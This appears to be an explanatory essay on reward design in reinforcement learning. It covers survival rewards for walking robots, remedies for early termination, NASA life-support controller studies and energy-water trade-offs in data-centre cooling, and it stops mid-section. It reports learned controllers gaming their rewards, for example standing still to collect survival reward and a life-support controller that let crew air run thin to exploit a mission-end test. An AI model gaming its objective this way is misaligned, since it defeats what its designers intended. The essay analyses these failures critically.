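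Rewarding the robot only at the end of the episode had advantages that justified the correction. The robot could choose its own route and pace, and it climbed stairs with 40-centimetre steps in at least 95 per cent of attempts. A robot trained to follow a set speed reached the same success rate only on steps up to 22 centimetres high. When the reward period at the end was too short, however, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target just before the episode ended, much like the Hopper that threw itself forward at its deadline.

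### When standing still pays enough

A larger c makes quitting less attractive and shortens the delays, which are both reasons to set it high. Reda and colleagues tested three values of c on a simulated two-legged walker that can move only forwards and backwards. They trained it with TD3, an algorithm that learns to estimate the return of each action and adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. They did ten training runs for each value, using the same set of random seeds, and scored every policy without the survival reward to make the comparison fair.

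| Survival reward per step | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Falls forward; a basic walk is too hard to discover |
| 1 (the default) | Much the highest score |
| 5 | Balances but never steps forward |

With a survival reward of 5, walking well still earns a higher return than standing still, because a walker that stays up for the whole episode collects the same survival reward plus the reward for moving forward. The failure occurs because a learner has to walk badly first, and each fall forfeits all the survival reward that would have followed.

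The standard humanoid benchmark shows how large this effect can be. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, part of the documentation for Gymnasium, the default reward at each step is:

- 5 for being "healthy", which means that the torso is between 1 and 2 metres above the ground
- plus 1.25 × forward speed in metres per second
- minus 0.1 × the sum of the squared motor commands
- minus a small cost for strong contact forces.

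An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, or 15 simulated seconds. The humanoid has 17 motorised joints, and each command lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so the motor penalty is at most 0.1 × 17 × 0.4² = 0.272 per step. Contact forces aside, a humanoid that stands still for a full episode earns between 4,728 and 5,000. Walking at 1 metre per second adds 1,250. The humanoid would have to run at 4 metres per second to earn as much from moving as from not falling.

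Now suppose that a beginner can move at 1 metre per second but falls with probability p at each step. Ignoring the motor and contact costs, standing is worth 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500 at γ = 0.99, and walking is worth

6.25/(1 − 0.99 × (1 − p))

Walking is better only if p, the chance of falling at each time step, is below about 0.25 per cent, so the beginner has to stay up for about 400 time steps on average, or six seconds. With a survival reward of 1, it has to stay up for only about 80 time steps, or 1.2 seconds. With a survival reward of 0, any forward movement is better than standing, even a forward fall. The walker that Reda and colleagues used has a different body and reward, but this arithmetic matches the order of their results.

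*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) reports the standing-still problem with a very different algorithm. The method makes small random changes to a policy's parameters, runs whole episodes with the changed policies and moves the parameters in the directions that scored best. With the default survival rewards, it found policies that made the simulated robots stand still for a thousand steps. The researchers subtracted the survival reward during training and restored it only for the final scoring. Trained this way, the humanoid reached average scores above 11,500, the highest reported at the time.

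Mania and colleagues got better results without the survival reward, but the walker trained by Reda and colleagues failed without it. The learning algorithm is a likely cause of the difference, though the robots and simulators also differed, so the two results can't confirm it. Mania and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's designers included the reward to help policies that choose actions partly at random. The randomness keeps these policies moving, so they are less likely to settle into standing still. Mania and colleagues used policies without this randomness. If their explanation is right, the appropriate value of c depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

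The way a policy controls the joints also affects whether it gets stuck standing still to collect the survival reward. Reda and colleagues compared policies that set the force at each joint with policies that set a target angle, which a simple lower-level controller then holds. With target angles, the policy can stand by sending the same angles at every step, and training was more likely to get stuck there, especially for the two-legged walker. They solved this without changing the reward by starting the walker in more varied poses for its first 180,000 training steps.

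A large survival reward also distorts published results. Earlier studies counted the humanoid task as learned at scores of 2,500 or 5,280. A humanoid can reach 2,500 by standing for about half an episode, and Mania and colleagues point out that it can score more than 5,000 by standing until the end and then falling forward. They argue that reaching these thresholds is weak evidence that a humanoid can walk, and used 6,000 instead.

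The effect of a survival reward also depends on how the code defines survival. Before version 5 of the humanoid benchmark, the code could give the healthy reward for a step on which the humanoid was unhealthy. This made little difference with the default settings, because a fall ends the episode and the humanoid gained at most one extra reward of 5, for the step on which it fell.

A survival reward that checks only whether the robot is upright can miss serious damage, even if it detects every fall correctly. In *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision*, Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained a small four-legged robot with a reward that mainly penalises energy use, plus penalties meant to protect the hardware. A version trained without vision for comparison got down a real staircase in every trial by dropping onto each step and steadying itself, but the impacts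 dislocated the robot's rear right leg.

### Four remedies and what they distort

Designers change the reward in several ways to stop a controller from ending its runs early. Each change also affects how much the controller would lose in a failure. The table applies four of these changes to the habitat, with c = 1 and γ = 0.99, and assumes a resource cost of 5 an hour when the plants run at full power. The last column gives the loss from a failure when every later hour would have been ordinary.

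| Remedy | Ordinary hour (k = 0.42) | Faulty hour (k = 1.2) | Full-power hour (k = 5) | Loss from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | −0.2 | −4 | 58 |
| Add a positive offset of 1 | 1.58 | 0.8 | −3 | 158 |
| Clip the total at zero | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| Multiply survival by efficiency, 1 − k/5 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0 | 92 |
| Subtract 25 at termination | 0.58 | −0.2 | −4 | 83 |

A positive offset is a larger c. It makes surviving the faulty hour worthwhile, but it also nearly triples the loss from a failure. For a robot that is still learning to walk, the same increase makes standing still more attractive.

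Offsets remain in use on advanced robots. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, train walking controllers for two Atlas humanoids from Boston Dynamics and the smaller Unitree G1. In the first stage of training, the robot earns reward for matching recorded human movement. For an error e, measured relative to the normal variation in the recording, each part of the reward is proportional to

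5 × exp(−e/10) − e²

This turns negative once e passes about 2, and errors early in training can easily be larger. The episode also ends if the robot's torso strays too far from the recorded posture, so without an offset, a robot that was doing badly could avoid further negative rewards by straying far enough to end the episode. Zhang and colleagues add a constant survival reward at every step to discourage early termination and keep the total positive, and they retain it when they later train the robot to follow steering commands.

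The resulting controllers work on all three robots, but the experiments do not show how much the offset contributes, because they compare training stages and mixtures of tasks, not survival rewards. In one of those comparisons, a policy trained in a single stage took a few steps sideways and then settled into a near-standing posture, despite the command to keep moving. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning whole-body movement from limited sensor data. A survival reward would make such a posture more rewarding, but they did not test whether it contributed.

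**Clipping** replaces any negative total reward for a step with zero, so continuing never scores worse than stopping. Schmidgall and Hays (2023), in *Synaptic Motor Adaptation*, use it to prevent "self-terminating solutions" when training a four-legged robot. They note that it requires more careful tuning at the start. This is probably because an untrained robot's total is often negative, and clipping then hides how bad each step was. In their reward, following the commanded speed and turn perfectly adds 1.5 and each collision subtracts 1, so a step with three collisions and a step with six will normally both score zero.

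In the habitat, clipping also removes the penalty for wasting more energy once an hour's reward has fallen to 0. Suppose the plants need 30 kilowatt-hours over ten hours. Spreading the energy evenly earns 10 × 0.58 = 5.8 without discounting. If the controller uses all 30 in one hour, that hour scores 0 instead of −2.12 and the other nine earn 0.88 each, for a total of 7.9. A 50-kilowatt-hour burst would also earn 7.9. Without clipping, the even schedule and the 30-kilowatt-hour burst would both earn 5.8, and the 50-kilowatt-hour burst would earn less.

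**Multiplying survival by efficiency** also keeps the reward from going negative. In *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples*, Ordonez-Apraez, Agudo and colleagues (2021) give a simulated robot a reward of 1 for each step it survives, multiplied by two scores between 0 and 1. One score falls as the motors use more power, and the other falls as they exert more torque. The designers don't have to choose a separate c.

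The efficiency score still contains a choice of survival reward, however. In the table, 1 − k/5 equals (5 − k)/5, which is a survival reward of 5 minus the resource cost, all divided by 5. The designer has in effect set c to the highest cost the plants can run up. Dividing every reward by the same number changes no decision, so the loss from a failure, measured against the resource cost, is 458 rather than 92. This is far more than with any other remedy in the table.

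For the same reason, efficiency barely affects the score when the maximum is far above normal use. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues describe their robots' joints as greatly overpowered. A gait that used 5 per cent of the maximum power and torque would score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and halving both would raise the score only to 0.95. The product also contains no reward for walking. The robot has to keep moving because the episode ends if its centre of mass strays too far from a reference path that moves forward at the required speed. The habitat has no such path, so the efficiency score would favour the least active plants that keep the crew alive.

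**A termination penalty** leaves the reward for each hour unchanged, so a very costly hour still scores lower than a costly one. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 25 has about the same effect as raising c by 0.25, and too large a penalty makes the controller overcautious, just as too large a c does. The penalty is also easy to misapply. If the code treats a time limit as a termination, the controller loses 25 for completing a successful run.

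A penalty that arrives only once per episode may also be harder to learn from. Rudin and colleagues found that when the main reward was given only at the end of the episode, their algorithm had more trouble predicting returns, and changing the random seed could make a training run fail. They made training more stable by doubling the number of consecutive steps collected from each robot before every update and by cutting episodes from 20 seconds to 6. Habitat engineers would have less freedom to shorten episodes, because a water recycler that is short of power takes more than five hours to fail.

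## What did learning programs do when rewarded for keeping a life-support system running?

In 2001, Kortenkamp and colleagues gave their learning programs a survival reward of one point for every hour that a simulated mission lasted, with no penalty for using resources. Their best program kept the mission going more than twelve times as long as a simple hand-written rule. The program repeatedly let the crew's air and water run very low before topping them up from the stores.

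Hand-written software could already run life support at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where the study took place. During one crewed 90-day test, it worked around the clock for 73 days. But small changes to the hardware or the goals required expensive reprogramming. Engineers had to stop the software, change its settings by hand and restart it even to recalibrate a sensor. Filters also clog and pumps break, so the best settings change during a mission. Kortenkamp and colleagues hoped a learning controller would adapt to such changes by itself.

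### The simulated habitat

The simulation advances in ticks, nominally an hour each. Each of the four crew members starts with one unit of clean air, one of water and one of food. In every tick, the crew turns its supplies into exhaled air, waste water and "science", the study's measure of useful work. An air plant turns exhaled air back into the same amount of clean air if it gets at least one unit of energy. A water plant recovers about 97 per cent of the waste water and sends half of its output to the crew and half to the crops. The crops die permanently if they get too little energy for more than a week or too little water for more than five days.

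Each supply also has a store that holds enough for 25 ticks: 100 units of air, 100 of food and 200 of water. In any tick the controller can draw on a store instead of using the output of the matching plant, which saves energy. It also sets how hard the crew works:

| Activity level | Science per unit of supplies | Air given back | Water given back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 95% | 95% |
| Medium | 0.6 | 85% | 85% |
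| High | 0.9 | 95% | 75% |

The 95 per cent for air at high activity breaks the pattern and looks like a misprint, but the study's results fit it.

As in the earlier examples, the mission ends when clean air stays below 0.25 units per person for more than 3 ticks, or clean water does for more than 10 ticks. It also ends when food stays below 0.25 units per person per day for more than 20 ticks.

In most of the experiments, sunlight renewed the energy supply at every tick, so energy did not run out, but air did. The crew gave back at most 95 per cent of the air it took in, and the air plant could clean only what it received, so only the store could make up the loss. Every mission therefore had to end, and its length depended mainly on how the controller used the stores.

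### Learners that lost to a simple rule

The first program used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state. Kortenkamp and colleagues tried two rewards. One gave a point for each tick survived, and the other equaled the amount of science produced in each tick. Both subtracted 10,000 when the mission ended. Every mission ended, and neither reward was discounted, so this penalty could not change which policy was best.

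But the penalty may have made learning harder. The state recorded only the controller's current settings: the energy sent to each plant, the activity level and the stores in use. It left out how much air or water remained, so the same state could be harmless at tick 5 and fatal at tick 30. Each new result also replaced 90 per cent of the old estimate, so a single fatal tick could outweigh everything the program had learned about an action.

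The results varied widely. One experiment with 6,000 training steps produced a 38-tick mission and 185 units of science, while another with 20,000 steps produced a 23-tick mission and 98 units. In the best series of runs rewarded for duration, the program also reached 38 ticks. A simple rule that used up the stores before relying on the plants kept the crew going for 56 ticks and produced 324 units of science. When rewarded for science, Q-learning produced almost as much, 322 units, in only 20 ticks.

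Kortenkamp and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, which tests a population of candidate solutions, keeps the best, and makes new candidates by altering and recombining them. Each candidate was a string of 11 bits that fixed the energy settings, the activity level and the use of the stores for the whole mission. Its score was either the number of ticks raised to the fifth power or the total science cubed. These powers widen the gaps between candidates' scores without changing their ranking.

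All ten runs scored on science ended with missions of 26 ticks and about 184 units of science. All ten runs scored on duration ended with missions of 31 ticks, but five of them produced between 49 and 52 units of science and the other five between 141 and 148.

The survival score did not distinguish these ten results, probably because they came from high and low activity. High activity yields three times as much science as low activity from the same supplies, and 148 is almost exactly three times 49. Both levels give back 95 per cent of the air, so the crew lasts equally long at either. With a loss of 5 per cent per tick, four units of air fall below the limit of one unit after 28 ticks, and the mission ends three ticks later, after 31 in total. Medium activity gives back only 85 per cent, so by the same calculation the mission would end after about 12 ticks.

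The score ruled out medium activity because it used up air, but it didn't distinguish between low and high activity, so chance decided between them. In half the runs, a designer who cared about science would have lost two-thirds of it without seeing any difference in the score. Even a tiny extra reward for science would have given the two groups of runs different scores.

### A mission of 702 ticks

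The simple rule uses the stores first and then switches to the plants, which a fixed group of settings cannot do. Kortenkamp and colleagues therefore had the genetic algorithm search for a sequence of settings, which the controller repeated in a loop until the mission ended. They added one step at a time, required each longer sequence to beat the best shorter one, and stopped when further steps brought no improvement.

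The improvement was very large:

| Controller | Scored on | Ticks | Science | Science per tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | Duration | 31 | 49–148 | 1.6–4.8 |
| Fixed settings | Science | 26 | 184 | 7.1 |
| Stores first (hand-written) | – | 56 | 324 | 5.8 |
| Repeated sequence | Duration | 702 | 1,243 | 1.8 |
| Repeated sequence | Science | not reported | over 1,800 | – |

The 702-tick controller let the crew's air and water fall to very low levels, then drew on the water store and, soon afterwards, the air store. It repeated this until the air store ran out at tick 671 and the water store at tick 675. The mission ended about 30 ticks later, when the crew's air had run down again.

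If each draw on the air store supplies the usual four units, the store holds enough for 25 draws, or one about every 27 ticks over the 671 ticks. At a loss of 5 per cent per tick, four units shrink to 1.001 units in 27 ticks, just above the one-unit minimum in the mission-end test. The controller seems to have waited about as long as it could without letting the air fall below that limit. If so, the crew spent nearly half its time with less than half its normal air.

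Kortenkamp and colleagues presented the pulsing as a success. Their published thresholds suggest that it exploits the mission-end test, but they did not check this, as they could have by moving the threshold. If the mission had ended at half a unit of air per person instead of a quarter, the same arithmetic gives a draw every 13 ticks and a mission of about 340 ticks. About half of the 702 ticks would then be due to where the designers set the limit.

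The controller's all-or-nothing choices can explain the pulses themselves, without any fault in the reward. In any tick the controller either used a store or did not, so it could not add a little stored air every hour. Occasional full draws were the only way to spread a limited store over a long mission, so rationing would have looked like pulsing under any reward. The reward does affect how low the air falls between draws, and a reward of one point per tick gives the controller no reason to draw earlier than the test requires.

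The controller did not use all the leeway the test allows. Air may stay below the limit for three ticks without ending the mission, so based on the air limit alone, the controller could have spaced its draws 31 ticks apart and made the mission last about 800 ticks. The water rule is even looser. If the count of low ticks restarts whenever the supply recovers, a crew can go without water for ten hours, get a normal ration for one hour, and repeat this for as long as the supplies last. A threshold with a waiting time is a reasonable way to decide when to stop a simulation, but a survival reward also uses it as a measure of what people need, which it measures poorly.

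Whether the 702-tick mission counts as reward hacking depends on what its designers wanted. The policy produced nearly four times as much total science as the simple rule, though less than 70 per cent of what the search for science achieved, so it was a good policy if they wanted as much science as possible. But science per tick fell from 5.8 to 1.8, which made it a bad policy if they wanted a crew that could work normally. Some of that fall may have come from low activity rather than thin air, since the duration score did not reward making the crew work hard.

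The simulation leaves out the worst harm from shortages, which is their lasting effect on the crew. Science output in each tick depends only on the supplies in that tick, so a crew that has gone short for hours returns to full output as soon as supplies recover. No reward could have corrected this until engineers added lasting effects to the model.

### Pulsing under a richer reward

Kortenkamp and colleagues then went back to Q-learning and used what the genetic algorithm had found to redesign the state. The program could now observe how much air and water the crew was giving off, whether each store was more than half full, and whether more than nine ticks had passed since the last draw. It no longer set the energy or the activity level, and decided only which stores to use. The reward multiplied five quantities together:

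science² × water in store × waste water × air in store × exhaled air

Exhaled air and waste water indicate how much clean air and water the crew received, so this reward falls when supplies run low. The program still learned to pulse, so counting ticks cannot be the only cause of the behaviour. But the formula also multiplies by what is left in the stores, so each draw lowers the reward for every later tick. The formula therefore rewards keeping air in the stores as well as supplying it, and the stores were still all-or-nothing.

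Training never stabilized. The missions recorded during one run lasted between 45 and 176 ticks, and the last lasted only 77. The best mission produced 910 units of science in total, about half of the 1,800 that the repeated sequence reached, although Kortenkamp and colleagues describe the program's science as equal to the genetic algorithm's.

### The BioSim studies

The next simulator, BioSim, was far more realistic. Kortenkamp and Bell (2003) describe it in *Simulating Advanced Life Support Systems for Integrated Controls Research*. It still advances in hourly steps, but it models oxygen, carbon dioxide, growing wheat and a crew that sleeps, exercises and works. They based its air and water systems on hardware that NASA had recently tested. Sensors and controls are noisy and parts can break down, so a controller has to deal with leaks and faulty equipment that the 2001 simulation did not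 contain.

The score was still the length of the mission in hours. As a demonstration, Kortenkamp and Bell used a genetic algorithm to choose the starting conditions, such as the size of the crew and the capacity of the stores. After about 600 trials, mission length levelled off near the theoretical limit. This is an odd score if the algorithm can change the size of the crew, because each extra person uses air, water and food, so the easiest way to lengthen the mission is to send fewer people.

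Kortenkamp and Bell treat how to evaluate controllers as an open question and propose a different measure, which they call mission productivity. It depends on how long and how well the crew works on tasks that matter to the mission, and it falls when people lack oxygen, water, food, sleep or exercise. This measure would have distinguished among the ten missions that lasted 31 ticks and penalized long spells of thin air. But it needs a model of how shortages affect people's work, which is harder to build than a test for when a mission is over.

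In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Control Life Support Systems* (2004), Klein, Subramanian and colleagues trained a controller in the BioSim simulation to maximise mission length. The controller found "unobvious strategies" and outperformed one designed by an expert by exploiting nonlinearities in the simulation, where the output of a process is not proportional to its input.

A nonlinearity can be a real property of the equipment or a product of the model, like the 2001 rule by which an air plant cleans everything with one unit of energy and nothing with slightly less. If a real water plant recovers more water per unit of energy when it runs at full power for half the day, a controller that switches it on and off has found a saving that the expert missed. Engineers can't tell the two cases apart from the length of the simulated mission. They would have to run the strategy on real hardware,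 or at least on a more detailed model of the process.

Kortenkamp (2001), in *The Roles of Machine Learning in Robust Autonomous Systems*, had already asked how detailed a simulation must be before its results apply to a physical system. He also suggested that engineers use learning to explore what is possible and find out which controls matter, then write the control software themselves, which avoids part of the problem. An engineer who saw the pulsing policy in 2001 could have kept the spacing between draws and rejected the long spells of thin air.

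Quasny and Pyeatt (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Control of a Simulated Life Support System*, trained a controller for the water system alone. It lengthened the mission until lack of water no longer ended it. A Texas Tech University thesis with the same title reports that the mission lasted nearly 450 days, or about 10,800 hourly ticks, despite noisy sensors and unreliable controls. The thesis concludes that the water policy is effective, because the mission ended for another reason.

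That conclusion is fair to the extent that the water controller kept the water supply from failing first. But once another failure stops the mission at 450 days, every water controller that could have lasted longer gets the same score, whether it had a day's water left or a year's. Mission length also doesn't show how the water controller affected the other systems. If it drew so much power that the air or food supply failed sooner, the mission would still have ended for a reason other than water. To rule this out, the researchers would need to know what ended the mission, and whether it would have happened later with a water controller that used less power.

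*Application of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning to RLSS Material Circulation Control System* (2004) argues that a central controller may not cope with a large habitat in which people and plants behave unpredictably and equipment wears out. But if each subsystem has its own controller, a shared reward for survival makes it hard to tell which controllers contributed, and separate rewards can lead each one to protect its own supply at the expense of the rest.

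### From staying alive to staying in range

More recent work tends to set a different goal. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025), a survey of artificial intelligence in space, describes life-support control as keeping the habitat's closed loop within safe bounds. A reward for this goal depends on conditions in every hour, unlike a constant survival reward.

Rines (2023), in *A Methodology for Resilience-based Design of an Environmental Control and Life Support System*, tested rewards of this kind with modern learning algorithms. The controller lost reward whenever oxygen left a target range, and it kept learning after its initial training so that it could adjust to new faults. Rines compared a linear penalty, proportional to the distance from the range, with a quadratic one, proportional to the square of that distance. The controller with the linear penalty adapted better to disturbances.

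The linear and quadratic penalties treat pulsing differently. Suppose oxygen is either two units below the range for one hour or one unit below it for two hours. The linear penalty totals 2 in both cases, so it doesn't favour the shallower shortage. The quadratic penalty totals 4 for the deep shortage and 2 for the shallow one. For a crew that can tolerate slightly thin air but not very thin air, the quadratic form is closer to what the designers want, although the controller in these experiments performed better with the linear one. Either would have penalised the deep lows of 2001, provided the range started well above a quarter of the normal supply.

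A better goal did not make the controller reliable. Rines also trained a controller for a more complex habitat, with eight measurements to observe and six settings to choose. It learned to run the habitat in normal conditions but struggled to adapt to unexpected problems, when a crew far from Earth would need it most.

Crops add a further difficulty because they respond slowly and recycle air and water as well as providing food. In April 2025 the French aerospace institute ISAE-SUPAERO (2025) advertised a doctoral project on using reinforcement learning to grow plants in such a life-support system. The plants are to grow well while using as little of the habitat's limited resources as possible, so the student will have to decide how to weigh growth against the use of resources such as water.

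## Can energy, water and survival be added into one score?

Engineers can always add energy, water and survival into one score, but they first have to decide how much each is worth relative to the others. Adding them up also rules out some sensible compromises, whatever weights the engineers choose.

### Weights as exchange rates

The habitat's reward weights an hour of survival at 1, a kilowatt-hour at 0.1 and a litre of water at 0.2. Only the ratios between these weights affect which policy is best. A litre counts as much as 2 kilowatt-hours, and an hour of survival counts as much as 10 kilowatt-hours or 5 litres.

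These rates also determine how much water the crew's survival is worth. At γ = 0.99, an ordinary future has a discounted return of 58, which equals the penalty for 290 litres of water, or about 20 days' use. If the only way to save the crew were to release 300 litres at once, the policy with the highest return would let them die. An engineer who chose 0.2 per litre to discourage waste probably never compared that penalty with the value of the crew's survival.

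A weighted sum also applies the same weights in every state. Using a litre lowers the score by 0.2 whether the tank is full or nearly empty, although a litre matters far more to the crew when little is left. The controller saves the last few litres only because running out would end the episode.

### How a change of scale changes the weights

Suppose an engineer replaces the habitat's water meter with one that reads in gallons and leaves w₂ at 0.2. A gallon is about 3.8 litres, so the penalty per litre falls from 0.2 to 0.053, and a litre now carries the same penalty as about half a kilowatt-hour instead of two. The reward for an ordinary hour rises from 0.58 to 0.67, although the habitat uses as much water as before.

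Software that automatically rescales the terms can have the same effect during training. If it divides energy use by its recent average, then when a controller learns to halve its consumption, the penalty for each kilowatt-hour it still uses doubles.

Published weights carry the same risk. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Humanoid* page describes a version of the humanoid benchmark with separate objectives for forward speed and control cost, and gives weights of 1.25 and 0.1 for combining them into the original reward. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses 1.25 for speed, but 0.001 for control cost. The two control cost weights may apply to the same penalty on different scales, since the Farama page notes that the scale changed in version 5. If so, copying the weight from one version to the other would make the penalty 100 times too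 large or too small.

A benchmark for heating and cooling controllers tries to prevent this by fixing the scale in advance. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, generate 6,000 simulated buildings of six types, from houses to medium-sized offices. The reward at each step is

r = −(average over zones of (temperature − target)²) − w × E/τ

where E is the energy used per square metre and τ is the average that a standard, non-learning controller uses in the same type of building and climate. Because τ comes from a fixed controller, it doesn't move as the learner improves. A weight of w = 0.5 makes a step of normal energy use as costly as a temperature error of 0.7 °C in every zone, and w = 5 makes it as costly as an error of 2.2 °C.

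Even with this correction, the same weight led to different compromises in different buildings. Taboga and colleagues trained controllers with the weight w set to 0, 0.5, 1 and 5. Higher weights reduced energy use. Temperatures hardly got worse in the medium office, but in the small office, controllers trained with high weights switched the heating and cooling off.

Normalising fixes the weight of energy relative to comfort in the reward, but the comfort a controller gives up also depends on how much comfort is lost for each kilowatt-hour saved in the particular building. Rescaling the reward cannot equalise this loss across buildings. The benchmark's designers settled on a weight of 0.5 after seeing that it produced no such failures in their test buildings.

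### The Pareto front and the points that no weights reach

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. With positive weights, the policy with the highest weighted sum is always on the front, but some policies on the front don't have the highest weighted sum under any choice of weights.

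Suppose the habitat has three possible policies, scored on the energy and water they save over a mission:

| Policy | Energy saved | Water saved | Score at energy weight 0.3 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save energy only | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Save water only | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Neither one-sided policy dominates the compromise, because each saves nothing of one resource. With a weight of w on energy and 1 − w on water, the energy-only policy scores 10w, the water-only policy scores 10(1 − w) and the compromise scores 4. The larger of 10w and 10(1 − w) is always at least 5, so the compromise never wins. An engineer who tunes w sees the controller switch from saving only water to saving only energy as w passes 0.5, and may conclude that no compromise exists.

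The engineer can lose something by giving up the compromise policy, which saves 4 of each resource, even though tossing a coin before each mission to choose between the one-sided policies saves 5 of each on average. Every mission chosen by coin toss still ends with 10 of one resource saved and none of the other. If a crew needs to save at least 3 of both to last until the next supply ship, only the compromise works.

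Other scoring rules can select the compromise. *PA2D-MORL* (Hu and Luo, 2024), which presents a method for training robots on several objectives, acknowledges that weighted sums cannot reach such points and suggests the Tchebycheff approach for future work. In its simplest form, this approach scores a policy by its largest shortfall from an ideal result. If the ideal is to save 10 of each resource, the one-sided policies both fall short by 10 and the compromise by only 6. A constraint requiring savings of at least 3 of each would also select the compromise. However, the larger of two shortfalls in mission totals is not a sum of hourly rewards, so standard reinforcement learning cannot optimise it without changes to the algorithm or the state.

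### Electricity and water in data-centre cooling

The habitat's trade-off between energy and water also arises in data centres, on a large scale. A dry cooler releases the servers' heat into the outside air, so it cannot cool anything below the temperature of that air. Evaporating water can cool further, down to the wet-bulb temperature, which is lower than the air temperature unless the air is saturated. On a hot day, a facility that evaporates water therefore needs less electricity for fans and chillers.

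Han, Li and colleagues (*Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, 2026) report from industry disclosures that evaporative cooling systems use 10 to 35 per cent less electricity than dry ones in peak summer conditions. For a computing load of 100 megawatts, they estimate that evaporative cooling cuts peak power demand by 30 megawatts and requires a supply of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water a day. If the full saving lasted all day, the facility would use 2.6 to 13 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour saved. The real figure is probably higher, because the saving shrinks in cooler hours.

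At the habitat's rate of 2 kilowatt-hours per litre of water, evaporation would never be worthwhile. A score that counts only electricity gives water no weight, so evaporation improves the score whenever it saves any electricity.

The data-centre industry's most common efficiency score, power usage effectiveness (PUE), leaves out water. PUE is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A site that evaporates water to lower its PUE from 1.35 to 1.20 gets a better score, however much water it uses. The Uptime Institute (2026) warns that the benchmarking data the industry uses to make decisions rarely include this trade-off.

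A companion score, water usage effectiveness (WUE), measures litres of water used per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. According to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026), seven of the twenty largest operators do not publish their WUE. Amazon Web Services, which has the lowest published WUE in that comparison, funded the research, though the researchers kept editorial control.

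A site scored only on its own water use would switch to dry cooling and draw more electricity, and power stations use water too.

However, saving water does not always use more electricity. The Uptime Institute also reports that well-designed dry systems can match the PUE of evaporative ones in a wide range of climates, with little or no water. Where they do, an evaporative site with the same PUE is not on the Pareto front, so an operator can prefer the dry design without deciding what a litre of water is worth.

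Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a learned controller that also reduced both energy and water use. The controller adjusts how much air flows into the building. Since the site uses energy and water to condition that air, supplying less of it saves both. In one pilot region, the controller cut the energy used by the supply fans by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average. It would score better than the old controller under any positive weights on those two quantities, so the choice of weights matters only when saving more of one means using more of the other.

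The exchange rate between water and electricity may need to change from hour to hour. Han and colleagues found that a data centre's water use on its peak day is often six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. Local water systems have to be large enough for that peak, which doesn't show up in an annual WUE figure. The electricity grid is often under strain in the same weather. Han and colleagues therefore recommend that operators use water to relieve the grid at its peak hours and use spare electricity to relieve the water system during heatwaves, which a controller with one fixed exchange rate cannot do.

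Converting everything to dollars doesn't settle the exchange rate between energy and water either. Han and colleagues value the water capacity for their 100-megawatt example at $12.5 million to $62.5 million. Building generators for the 30 megawatts that using the water saves would cost about $37 million in the southern United States and $71 million in the Northeast. The ranges overlap, so the cheaper choice depends on the site. Some places have no water capacity to sell. In Newton County, Georgia, one data centre asked for 6 million gallons a day, which could have used up the county's whole surplus.

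Learned controllers are also sensitive to how engineers design the reward. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that they cut cooling costs by a low double-digit percentage, but lists this sensitivity as a documented and unresolved problem.

### When the measured cost is itself a stand-in

Data centres measure electricity with a meter, but robot benchmarks usually don't measure it at all. The "energy efficiency" objective that Hu and Luo use is minus the sum of the squared motor commands, plus constants. This partly reflects energy use, because the heat an electric motor wastes grows roughly with the square of its torque. But it leaves out the mechanical power a joint delivers, which also depends on how fast the joint turns, and it penalises equal commands to a large motor and a small one by the same amount.

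The error is serious for a robot with very different motors. In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026) trained a two-wheeled robot that uses propellers to help it climb steps. The propellers use far more power than the wheels, and doubling their thrust takes about 2.8 times the power. The researchers measured thrust and power on the hardware, fitted formulas to the results and penalized the controller for estimated joules instead of the size of its commands.

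On 6-centimetre steps, the trained controller drew 286 watts on average. The best constant-thrust controller drew 391 watts and climbed a step about half as often.

A better measure of energy still needs a weight. Li and colleagues continued training copies of one controller with five different energy weights, and compared the energy used in runs that climbed exactly one step, so that a robot could not look efficient by giving up:

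| Energy weight | Energy per one-step run | Runs that climbed at least one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 740 J | 52.6% |
| 4 (chosen) | 658 J | 39.8% |
| 8 | 505 J | 11.8% |

Doubling the weight from 4 to 8 cut the energy used per climb by another 23 per cent, but it also cut the number of successful climbs by 70 per cent. Success was about the same at a weight of 6 as at 4, so almost all of that loss came between 6 and 8, and tests at only 4 and 6 would not have revealed it. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, though, so chance may account for part of the pattern.

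The calibrated charge also leaves out the extra current that a stalled wheel draws, because it estimates wheel power from the commanded speed. In tests on the real robot, the run that used the most energy was one in which the body jammed against a step. It used 1,788 joules, while successful climbs of two steps averaged 823.

*Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues, 2023) compares several stand-ins for energy use. The researchers wanted simulated pedestrians to move like real ones, who tend to walk at the speed that takes the least energy over a given distance. In their basic model, a walker uses 2.23 + 1.26v² joules per second per kilogram of body weight, where v is the speed in metres per second. The most efficient speed is then √(2.23/1.26), or about 1.3 metres per second.

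They trained crowds on different rewards and scored each crowd by the energy it used, plus a penalty for journeys unfinished after 20 seconds. All the rewards below except the first include a term for progress towards the goal. Lower scores are better.

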